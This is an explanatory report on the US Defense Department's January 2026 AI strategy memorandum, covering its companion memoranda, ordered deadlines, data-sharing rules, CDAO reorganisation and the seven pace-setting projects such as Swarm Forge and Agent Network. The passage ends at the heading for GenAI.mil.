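# The US Defense Department's January 2026 artificial intelligence strategy

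## What is the strategy, and what came before it?

The "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War" is a six-page memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered the American military to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) much faster. Hegseth signed it on 9 January 2026, and the Department of War (2026) published it three days later. It covers combat, intelligence and office work. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, in which each part of the military works out how it would have designed its work if today's AI had existed, then rebuilds it that way instead of only adding AI to existing routines. He argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

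The memorandum is an internal Department order. Hegseth addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in a region of the world or in a field such as cyberspace) and the directors of the defense agencies. It does not change any law, and it applies to AI companies only through their contracts with the Department. A classified annex, sent separately, covers further projects.

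The strategy's first page is stamped 9 January. Some reports, including GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, give the signing date as 12 January, which was the day of publication. Work on the text probably began in 2025, since its file number ends in 25, while the file numbers of the two memoranda released with it end in 26.

Hegseth presented the strategy at Starbase, the Texas launch site of the rocket company SpaceX, with SpaceX's chief executive Elon Musk as host. In the speech, officially transcribed as the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said the Department should work as Musk does, by questioning every requirement, deleting the foolish ones and speeding up. He also announced that the Department would add Grok, the model from Musk's AI company xAI, to GenAI.mil later that month. This website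 gives the Department's roughly three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI. The Department had opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini.

### The companion memoranda

Hegseth signed one of the two accompanying documents, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). It made a single official the chief technology officer for the whole Department and replaced three coordinating councils with one "action group" under that officer. Six organizations now work under the officer's lead, including the office that runs the AI strategy and DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency. Each must show in a yearly review that it has given the military an advantage in fighting.

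The other document is the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), on the Deputy Secretary's letterhead. Advana, the Department's main data and analytics platform, dates from Donald Trump's first term. The Deputy Secretary ordered it split into three programs. A new War Data Platform is to give AI applications across the Department standard access to data. A financial program is to help the Department pass an audit of its fiscal year 2028 accounts, and a third team is to move the remaining applications to the new platform. In Texas, Hegseth explained the plan's emphasis on data by complaining that too much of it sat in the databases of individual programs, where neither operators nor engineers could find it.

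Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defense contractors, treats the three memoranda as one coordinated program, and they make most sense together. Hegseth's speech is a less exact guide to them, and where it differs from a memorandum, the memorandum is the order. For instance, he told the audience that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, was getting a new legal status "effective today", but in the innovation memorandum he had only told his staff to prepare the papers for certifying that change to Congress.

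### Names and offices

Under Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, the Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary title (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Officials' titles changed in the same way, so Hegseth signs as "Secretary of War". Older laws and many news reports still use "Defense".

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, who ranks below Hegseth, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, receive monthly reports on the strategy's flagship projects. Michael is the chief technology officer whom the innovation memorandum put in charge. In the Department of War's 12 January news release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, he promised that the Department would match the pace of the American AI industry.

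Most of the daily work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose abbreviation also refers to its head. In the same speech, Hegseth announced that Cameron Stanley would lead the office. According to his official biography, the CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*, he ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, in 2021 and 2022, and came to the job from Amazon's cloud business. The office had lost many senior leaders and technical staff over the preceding year, according to DefenseScoop's *Cameron Stanley emerges as frontrunner to be next Pentagon CDAO* (2026). Its previous permanent head, Douglas Matty, had stayed only from April to December 2025.

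### The earlier documents

Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, and the Department released a public summary in February 2019, as FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. The summary (Department of Defense, 2018) already called for faster adoption, and warned that without AI the Department would be left with outdated systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people". It also made "leading in military ethics and AI safety" one of five lines of effort, under which it promised to fund research on reliable systems and develop new ways of testing them.

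A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was responsible for carrying this out and for coordinating the Department's larger AI projects. It started with fairly uncontroversial problems. One pilot project aimed to predict when equipment would need repair, and another to find the fire line in wildfires from aerial images. But the Department still had no ethical principles for AI, which was awkward because Google had recently stepped away from Project Maven, in which the military used AI to help analysts review surveillance video. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who led Maven and then the new center, told reporters that the work would go ahead while an advisory board drafted the principles.

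Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020, after the board had consulted experts and the public for 15 months. The wording is in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. There are five:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
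- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its methods and data.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

In June 2022 the Department followed up with its "Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway", which broke the principles down into tasks and gave each task to an office. By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined nine of the Department's AI strategies and plans. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that they did not fully describe the money required or the risks of adopting the technology.

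The last strategy before Hegseth's was the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023) reported that the CDAO wrote it and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks presented it in November 2023. The strategy replaced the 2018 strategy and a 2020 data strategy. Its purpose was again speed, this time to support better and quicker decisions on the battlefield. Hicks spoke of bringing AI into operations "responsibly and at speed", according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), and did not rank one above the other.

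### The political basis, and the CDAO's move

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within days signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Hegseth opens the strategy with that statement of policy. In July 2025 the White House added an AI Action Plan, which lists measures for the whole government, including a push for the Department to adopt AI. Hegseth also cites the plan, so the strategy is best understood as the military's part of a wider program.

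The plan's first visible effect on the Pentagon was to lower the CDAO's place in the hierarchy. The office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the Department's Chief Information Officer, two steps from the top. In December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed it and had the new office report directly to the Deputy Secretary, which Hicks later said was meant to give it more power. The CDAO also absorbed Advana, parts of Project Maven and a team of software specialists. On 14 August 2025, Feinberg moved the CDAO down a level, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Feinberg presented this as carrying out the Action Plan. One official would now oversee AI from research to use in the field.

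The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, by then retired, thought the troops would conclude that AI was no longer a priority, whatever the intention. Supporters answered that an AI office next to the laboratories would get new systems to the field sooner. The history of the Defense Innovation Unit, which had once reported to the same Under Secretary, gave the critics some support. Senior officials reportedly said the arrangement had limited the unit's influence, and Congress later required its director to report directly to the Secretary.

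Hegseth's January documents partly offset the demotion. The CDAO stays under Michael, but Feinberg receives monthly progress reports on its main projects, and Hegseth gave the office the power to release any of the Department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Shanahan's worry about a loss of priority therefore looks weaker. Officials told GAO in August 2026 that they were still revising the CDAO's charter to reflect its move a year earlier and expected to finish by April 2027.

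### What was new in 2026

The technology had changed since the first strategy in 2018, when the Department was thinking mostly of programs that did one job, such as recognizing objects in images. Hegseth's strategy depends on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build them, and the same model can summarize a report, write software or compare plans of attack. The strategy also relies on AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot might answer a question about fuel supplies, an agent could look up the stocks, find a shortage and draft the order.

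Before any such software runs on a military network, it needs an authorization to operate, a formal decision by a responsible official that the security risk is acceptable, based on a review of how the software works and what data it will handle. The tools on GenAI.mil, for example, are certified for sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Department of War's CDAO website. AI companies release new models every few months, so if each approval takes that long, soldiers will always be working with an old one. In Texas, Hegseth therefore described slow authorizations as an operational risk, according to Lopez's news story for the Department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

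Reporters disagreed about how sharp a break the strategy was. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) describes a clear contrast with the Biden administration's rules, which had barred defense agencies from using AI in ways that could cause unintended consequences. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy shares much with its 2023 predecessor, above all the wish to adopt commercial models quickly, but gives far more specific instructions and does not mention ethics. The strategy's text better supports Defense One's account. Hegseth does not name or repeal the 2020 principles, but tells the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new orders. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which came out after Hegseth's, still cites the 2023 strategy as its authority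 alongside his.

The larger change is in what the Department's leaders ask for and how they check it. The 2020 principles describe how staff should behave and set no deadlines. In 2023 the Department promised performance indicators but left them for later. Hegseth set deadlines in the new strategy. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and each flagship project must give a first demonstration within six months. The CDAO must measure how quickly the projects put AI into use and rank a wider group of AI efforts by speed and impact. Whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on how much people use it and what it does for the mission. The 2020 principles treated testing as part of making a system reliable, while the strategy lists "test and evaluation" with contracting and hiring among the areas from which Hegseth wants "blockers" removed.

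## What does the strategy order, and by when?

Hegseth's memorandum mixes orders with encouragement, often within one paragraph. An order gives a named office something to do or deliver. In the released text, Hegseth writes "I direct" or "I also direct" fifteen times and attaches a fixed deadline to five of these orders. Elsewhere he writes that an official "will" do something, which is equally binding because everyone he addresses is under his authority. When he declares that "speed wins", or wants staff to treat risk "as if we were at war", he gives no office a specific task. Such lines can still affect decisions, because officials can use them to infer what Hegseth prefers when an order is vague.

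The line between binding directives and statements about culture is not always obvious. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, counts the rules on data, new models and open architectures among the binding directives, but discusses the review of exercises that leave out AI as a matter of culture. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, knows the institution, but the review looks more like an order because Hegseth assigns it to the office that advises on the budget.

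The table lists the orders in the unclassified text, with dates counted from 9 January 2026. "Components" is the Department's word for its main parts, such as the military departments, commands and agencies. "Pace-setting projects" is Hegseth's name for the seven flagship projects.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Justify any refusal of a CDAO data request within seven days | The office that refuses |
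| 8 February (30 days) | Send current data catalogs to the CDAO | Military departments and other components |
| 8 February | Open intelligence data in the same way | Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security |
| 8 February | Choose at least three projects to "fast-follow" the pace-setting projects | Each military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity |
| 8 February | Name an AI Integration Lead | Each service chief and combatant commander |
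| 10 March (60 days) | Submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent | Each component |
| 9 April at the latest | Approve, reject or change those plans | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness |
| 9 April (90 days) | Set benchmarks for model objectivity | CDAO |
| 8 July (180 days) | Put the any-lawful-use clause into contracts for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
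| 9 July (six months) | Hold first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | Project leaders, with the units that will use the results |
| Every month | Report progress on the projects, and rank other AI efforts by speed and impact | Project leaders and CDAO |
| Every month | Convene the Barrier Removal Board | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Every quarter | Report to Hegseth on the services' plans for fighting with AI | A senior official on the Joint Staff |
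| Within 30 days of each public release | Deploy the latest AI models | CDAO, with the vendors |
| No date | Set metrics for speed, use and mission impact | CDAO |
| No date | Set criteria for experiments with AI | CDAO |
| No date | Bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy | CDAO |
| No date | Share what the projects build with the whole Department | CDAO |
| No date | Enforce open architectures | Program managers who buy AI |
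| No date | Use special hiring and pay powers | All components |
| No date | Review exercises that leave out AI | Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation |

Most of the undated work falls to the CDAO, which had just lost many of its senior people. Congress had also given the Department a list of tasks. Courtney points out that the annual defense act of 18 December 2025 required a Department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats such as model tampering and data leaks. The Barrier Removal Board can waive the Department's own rules, but not legal duties like this one.

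### The orders due in the first month

In a fast-follow project, a component copies an approach that a pace-setting project has already tried. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the foreign-policy think tank FPRI, explains why the order to run such projects could matter more than its length suggests. A few projects would sort out data access, security approvals and technical interfaces, and the order would then require everyone else to repeat what worked. Without it, the seven pace-setting projects might remain showpieces.

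No component has published its three choices. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that fast-follow efforts were "already underway" but named none. Other documents suggest that some choices were made late. The Marine Corps held a workshop on 9–12 March, a month after the deadline, and the slides, *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2026), list informing the fast-follow projects as one of its aims. In the AI strategy it cleared for release on 17 April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) still planned to "identify and execute" such projects and promised an implementation plan later. The Navy's strategy followed in July. It provides for picking out the most promising AI projects, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), but the announcement lists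 none. These documents don't prove that any component missed the deadline, since each could have sent the Pentagon a list in February and kept working on it.

Even less is public about the AI Integration Leads. Each is supposed to work with the CDAO so that a service or command develops its AI tools alongside its way of fighting, instead of buying a tool and then looking for a use. Neither the Air Force strategy nor Stanley's testimony mentions an Integration Lead, though the strategy gives many duties to "mission owners" and to the service's own data and AI office. Public documents do not show how many commanders appointed one.

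### How the data rule works

Hegseth told the CDAO to enforce the five existing "Data Decrees", which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued in the May 2021 Department of Defense memorandum "Creating Data Advantage". Under the first decree, all data belongs to the Department as a whole, so staff should share it as widely as possible. The second tells them to publish data in a federated catalog, a set of linked lists that each component keeps for its own holdings. According to Defense One's *DOD issues 5 'data decrees'* (2021), the third and fourth require programs to exchange data through automatic interfaces that no company owns and to store it in a form that does not depend on particular hardware or software. The fifth covers security, including encryption and control over who has access, according to GovConWire's *Kathleen Hicks Unveils Plans to Make DOD a Data Centric Organization* (2021).

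What Hegseth added was a procedure for disputes:

1. Each component catalogs its data and the ways to reach it, at every level of classification.
2. When a user with the right clearance and a "valid purpose" needs some of that data, the CDAO may direct the owner to release it, within security guidelines.
3. An owner who refuses the CDAO has seven days to justify this to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.
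4. Michael either resolves the dispute or sends it up to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg.

Suppose a team is building an AI agent that orders spare parts, and an Army office refuses to share its repair records. Before, the team might have had to keep asking. Now the CDAO can take up the request, and the Army office must explain its refusal to Michael within a week. The CDAO works for Michael, which should favor release. But Hegseth sets no deadline for Michael or Feinberg to decide and doesn't define a valid purpose, so an office determined to keep its data can still delay.

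In Texas, Hegseth described the rule as both tougher and narrower than it is in the memorandum. According to the Department of War transcript, he said that if data owners kept refusing, the Deputy Secretary could, within the law, reassign or dismiss staff or withhold money. The memorandum contains no such penalties. He also spoke of opening "all appropriate data", while the memorandum lets the CDAO direct the release of "any" data. Both versions cover intelligence data, which Hegseth described as locked behind "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes". Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers national security, including intelligence. Agencies often keep data collected under one title separate from data collected under the other.

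The main argument against the rule is about security. FPRI warns that forced sharing gives attackers more places to break in and helps foreign spies, especially if security work lags behind. An audit soon gave this concern some support. On 7 May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General (2026) reported on Advana, the CDAO's existing data platform. The CDAO had given 26 of 29 privileged users access without accurate and complete request forms. It also had no effective way to monitor who used the platform, and did not check whether incoming data was accurate and complete. CDAO officials said they had not thought the relevant federal standard applied to every source system, and partly blamed staff turnover and shortages. Advana drew on 437 systems, according to MeriTalk, so the weaknesses affected much more than one database. A component that wanted to refuse the CDAO could reasonably have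 cited this audit.

The Department of War later announced that an outside examiner had given the War Data Platform, Advana's successor, a clean opinion on its controls over financial reporting for the period from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026. The opinion is good evidence for the effort to pass an audit in 2028, but weaker evidence that the platform can safely hold intelligence or targeting data.

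Courtney raises a different problem. A catalog tells people what data exists but does not make it usable. The Army cannot do much with a Navy model trained on sonar recordings until it retrains the model on its own data. If the two services label their data differently or store it in different formats, engineers must convert it first, and testers face the same work when they check the model independently. Courtney therefore wants binding standards for the documents that describe datasets and models. This seems right, but the memorandum contains nothing that specific.

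Much of the practical work is now done through the War Data Platform. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that the government had awarded Accenture Federal Services a contract worth up to $821 million over five years to integrate the platform, which already used more than 700 data sources. A former senior defense official called the choice of a traditional consulting firm perplexing, because the government had hired the same kind of firm for Advana. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked why earlier contracts had not produced integrated data for military planning. The Pentagon replied that the first order under the contract required measurable results within six months.

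Stanley has a stronger answer to the critics. In June he said the platform had connected dozens of new data feeds during the war with Iran, at the request of the command doing the fighting. That is a real result, but the account comes from the head of the office responsible, and a combatant command's wartime request is about the easiest case for sharing data. It does not show whether an ordinary office now gets data it would previously have been denied.

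The catalogs were due on 8 February, but there is no public sign of who delivered them. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes the CDAO's deputy, Andrew Mapes, as saying in the spring that no AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order", but he did not discuss compliance. The Department has published no count of refusals or of disputes that reached Feinberg. A new data strategy for the whole Defense Department was still "pending" when the Air Force wrote its *DAF Data Strategy*.

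### Open architectures

Program managers who buy AI must enforce modular open architectures, meaning systems whose parts connect through documented interfaces so that engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A drone might use one company's software to recognize vehicles and another's to plan its route. If the interface between them is open, the military can install a better recognition program from a third company without changing the route planner. Being able to replace parts matters more for AI than for most equipment because the models change quickly.

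Hegseth wants the interfaces and their documentation to be good enough for an outsider to connect a new part "without prime contractor support". The prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, can often charge for every change or delay it. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, a defense market analyst's commentary, regards open architectures as a continuation of existing policy but notes that contractors will care about the phrase on prime contractor support. Holland & Knight explains that companies will have to reveal more about how their systems connect and organize data, while trying to protect the trade secrets inside. A company that has spent years on such a system has a fair interest in keeping some of this private, but the Department cannot replace a model within weeks if only one supplier knows how to attach it.

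The order has no deadline and no test for when documentation is "sufficient". Forecast International says several directives are so general that individual staff will decide what they mean, and this one is a good example. The result will depend on what program managers write into contracts. The Department has not reported how many managers have changed their contracts.

### Talent and computing power

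On talent, Hegseth ordered the whole Department to use its special hiring and pay powers, which let it recruit technical staff faster or pay them more than normal rules allow. He also wanted new programs from the government's personnel office, such as the Tech Force, which brings in people from industry and universities. Each component must send its plan to the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, who can change or reject it. This is one of the stricter orders in the memorandum, because someone other than the plan's author must approve it by a set date.

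Neither the plans nor the decisions on them are public. The services have described related work, but their descriptions do not show whether they complied. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) appeared on 30 December, ten days before Hegseth signed the strategy, so the Army cannot have created that path in response. In its own strategy, the Air Force promises basic AI training for everyone, clearer careers for specialists and performance reviews that consider AI skills, but it gives no hiring numbers. Stanley testified in May that the CDAO could now award some flexible contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years, and that this helped bring in engineers. However, the talent order was mainly about the Department's own staff, not contractors.

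The passage on computing power is closer to a statement of intent than an order. Hegseth writes that the Department will invest "substantial resources" in computing, from data centers to equipment at the front, and will help set technical standards for secure data centers, but he names no responsible office, amount or date. He plans to draw on private investment and on the Genesis Mission, a government program that is building a shared computing platform for science.

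Stanley's testimony filled in a design, called the AI Arsenal, with three tiers:

- National centers, each with at least 100 megawatts of computing, would train the largest models on classified data.
- Regional centers of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to a theater, for instance to local dialects in intercepted communications.
- Mobile units of up to one megawatt would travel with the forces and keep working without a network connection.

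The last tier fits the strategy's emphasis on combat, and recent attacks support the case for it. Stanley told the subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A force that relies on a distant data center loses its AI if an enemy destroys the building or cuts the connection. The plan was at an early stage. Stanley gave no cost or completion date, and said the Department would rent existing capacity from industry while it built its own.

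### The metrics, and exercises without AI

Hegseth asks for two sets of measurements. The first covers speed, measured by "deployment velocity", or how fast the pace-setting projects get AI into use, and "operational cycle time", which is roughly how long a military task takes from start to finish. The memorandum has no deadline for these, but in the speech Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days and said they would become benchmarks for programs across the Department. The second set covers how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Hegseth wants decisions about funding or retiring a system to be based "principally" on the second set.

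The approach is meant to work like a market. Small teams give users competing tools, and funding goes to the ones that help, rather than a committee choosing the best tool in advance. This could expose a program that sounds good in a plan but that nobody wants. However, it works only if the metrics reflect value, and use is much easier to measure than impact. A program that staff use once a year, in an emergency, would score badly on use even if it saved lives.

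Advana shows the risk of letting funding follow use. The platform grew quickly and had many users, so it would probably have received more money under such a rule. But Mapes told Federal News Network that many of its tools had perhaps not served the Department as a whole, although their users found them valuable. In the memorandum that broke Advana up, the Department of War attributed the platform's complicated structure to six years of growth.

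The Department has not published definitions for either set of metrics, or any decision to fund or end a program because of them. In testimony, Stanley gave Congress counts of users and AI agents, which measure use, and figures on faster targeting in the war. The targeting figures come from the older Maven Smart System, which is not one of the seven projects.

If a military exercise or experiment does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who analyzes the Department's spending, will review it for "resourcing adjustment", so its organizers could lose money. No results of these reviews are public. Commanders have some reason to add a token AI tool to an exercise to avoid a review. The CDAO's criteria for good experiments could prevent that by defining what counts as meaningful, but they have not appeared either. Some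 exercises should arguably exclude AI on purpose, since troops need to practice for network failures, but Hegseth makes no exception for them.

### What the public text leaves out

The memorandum gives no total budget. Hegseth points to existing AI programs, money from the One Big Beautiful Bill (the large 2025 tax and spending law) and the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which is funding the Department holds back to move later. He does not say how much any of these will provide. GAO's 2022 criticism of how the earlier plans handled costs applies here too.

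Hegseth also writes in the strategy of a race and of "AI-enabled adversaries", but he doesn't name an adversary or say how far ahead the United States is. This makes progress harder to judge, because a lead has to be measured against a particular rival. Stanley was more direct in May, when he linked the strategy to deterring China and compared Chinese state spending on energy and computing with American federal spending.

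The classified part might fill either gap. Besides the annex sent with the memorandum, Hegseth refers to "classified annexes" containing "special initiatives" that he also wants to speed up. The CDAO must rank these alongside the fast-follow projects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the strategy the seven public projects represent.

Less information was publicly available after November 2026, when the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The office's programs continued, but Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website no longer gave basic details of its priorities or structure. The leadership page listed only Stanley and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons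 would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

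## What are the seven pace-setting projects, and what have they produced?

Hegseth chose seven projects to show the rest of the Department how he wants AI work done. Emil Michael explained the thinking at a Washington event on 12 June 2026, transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said his office had started from something troops need, whereas earlier AI strategies were ideas on paper that one administration handed to the next. For instance, written orders in a conflict take weeks and a lot of paper, so his staff first asked how AI could produce them in an hour, and then which models and computer systems that would require.

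Hegseth gave each project one sentence in the memorandum, and some of the sentences are hard to follow. In plainer words, the aims are:

| Project | Field | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Let elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it, then expand what works |
| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents that support commanders, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
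| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Build simulations of war faster, and pass what they teach to developers and troops |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deter enemies through changing pressure with readable effects, instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff the leading commercial models, at every level of classification |
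| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out a standard way to build and deploy AI agents for administrative work |

Hegseth did not name the seven leaders. When the Department announced Swarm Forge and Agent Network, it identified only the office in charge, the CDAO. Outsiders therefore don't know whom to hold to account, even though the scheme depends on "single accountable leaders".

### Swarm Forge

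The aim of Swarm Forge could cover almost any weapon, and the memorandum does not mention drones. The CDAO narrowed that aim on 16 March by inviting companies to propose ways of making small drones work together. The CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), which set the terms of the invitation, required each company to fly at least four drones at once. The missions included aerial surveillance and "Find, Fix, Finish", the military's phrase for locating a target, tracking it and destroying it. Companies could also propose swarms that counter other drones, relay communications or deceive an enemy.

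The CDAO mainly wants to buy the software that coordinates a swarm. It requires each swarm to combine drones from several manufacturers, so a company cannot qualify by flying only its own models. Without this rule, the military might need a separate control system for every brand it owns. The drones must also keep working when an enemy jams radio links and satellite navigation. The CDAO therefore asked for control spread across the swarm, so that losing one drone does not stop the others, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

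Some other features on the list raise harder questions. The CDAO asked for software that recognizes targets automatically and can adjust its confidence threshold during a mission. Suppose a drone reports a tank only when the software's confidence is at least 90 percent. At a threshold of 60 percent, the drone would find more tanks but also mistake more trucks for tanks. The CDAO also wants swarms that do not follow a fixed script. These swarms would adapt better to surprises, but testers could not rely on one successful flight, since the next might go differently.

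The CDAO asked for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command". An officer who sends a swarm to search a valley and destroy any tanks there is arguably in command of it, but that would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should approve each strike.

Swarm Forge has moved quickly by Pentagon standards. Its main event, Crucible 2, was scheduled to start 14 weeks after the invitation and run from 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the CDAO received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies, ranging from Lockheed Martin to newer firms such as Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing. Two special operations commands and the Defense Innovation Unit helped to organize the event. Some of the companies would only watch, but the CDAO planned to give all of them contracts for further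 work. It intends to hold such an event every quarter and to produce complete packages of drones, software and tactics, ready for a combat unit within 90 days.

No results from Crucible 2 appear to be public, so it is unclear how well the swarms flew or whether any unit has received one. The military was already working on swarms before the strategy. On 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed it, a drone blew up an inflatable tank during a swarm demonstration at the same Florida base. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a likely customer for a working swarm. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have just set near-term deadlines for the command.

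### Agent Network

The Department announced Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the project's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The CDAO runs the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Central Command, which fought Iran earlier in the year, is not a partner.

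The project buys software to go on top of systems the military already has. Mapes told Federal News Network in the spring that the project would put agents into command systems such as Maven. Palantir, which built Maven, is one of the two main contractors. The other, Lumbra, is a newer company led by former soldiers and intelligence officers. It supplies orchestration software, which divides a job among several agents and combines their results.

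Suppose missile launchers leave a base at night. One agent might detect the movement in satellite images while another checks which aircraft are in range and when the weather will clear. The commander would then see a few courses of action, with the evidence for each, instead of waiting for several staffs to report separately.

The Department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, an important limit that leaves open how much the software influences a strike. An agent that presents three options has already left others out, and a commander in a hurry has little chance to find out why. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary on the strategy, warns that generative models in general can make operators too deferential by giving fluent recommendations with exact coordinates. At the launch the Department promised "rigorous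 testing" but gave no figures on how often commanders reject the agents' options or how often a human staff finds something the agents missed.

Two weeks earlier, Michael had described a smaller role for AI. He told the Hudson Institute audience that specialists draw up target lists without AI, and that AI then helps choose when to strike based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. Agent Network seems to go beyond this, since the Department also promises "faster identification". According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command had already used AI through Maven to generate targets in Iran.

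It is also unclear how much of the network existed in June. Stanley called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but most of the press release is in the future tense and the Department was still promising tests "throughout development", which suggests the project was closer to its start than to completion.

### Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant

Ender's Foundry presumably takes its name from *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about children who train for war in simulations. Mapes describes the project as a way to speed up simulation and testing with AI. Hegseth mentions two feedback loops, one between simulation and development and the other between simulation and operations. In the first, engineers would try a new system in a simulated battle, fix what fails and run the battle again. In the second, troops would rehearse in the simulation and send back what they learn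 in the field. Michael gave a related example without naming the project. He said engineers could use AI to build a "digital twin" of a weapon, a detailed computer model, to check whether the design works before anyone makes it.

The weak point of any such system is the simulated enemy. If the programmers are wrong about how an opponent's air defenses react, thousands of runs will only produce tactics that beat the wrong opponent. The second loop could correct this if troops have recently faced a similar enemy, but there is very little data of that kind for a war with China.

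Open Arsenal starts from technical intelligence, what analysts learn about foreign equipment by examining captured examples or recording its signals. The promise of weapons "in hours" is believable for software, but not for a new missile, which people have to design, test and manufacture. If analysts discover that an enemy drone has switched to a new radio frequency, engineers might update a jammer's software the same day. Michael's example of fast work falls between the two. He spoke of quickly building an equivalent of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, testing it and sending it to the war zone, but he did not present this as part of Open Arsenal. No contract award or demonstration for either Open Arsenal or Ender's Foundry appears to be public.

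Project Grant is the most obscure of the seven. Hegseth wants to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", and Mapes described the project in the same words. Deterrence means persuading a rival that attacking would do it more harm than good. Much of it depends on forces that stay in place, such as the American troops in South Korea, and on guesses about how the rival sees them. Under Project Grant, the Department would presumably vary its actions, such as sending ships or announcing an exercise, and use AI to analyze intelligence on how the rival responds.

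This would be useful if it worked, but the results may be harder to interpret than Hegseth hopes. A rival that does not attack may have been deterred or may never have planned to attack, and its behavior looks the same in both cases. Pressure can also provoke the rival, and a system that counted every visible reaction as a success would then reward the Department for making a crisis worse.

### GenAI.mil

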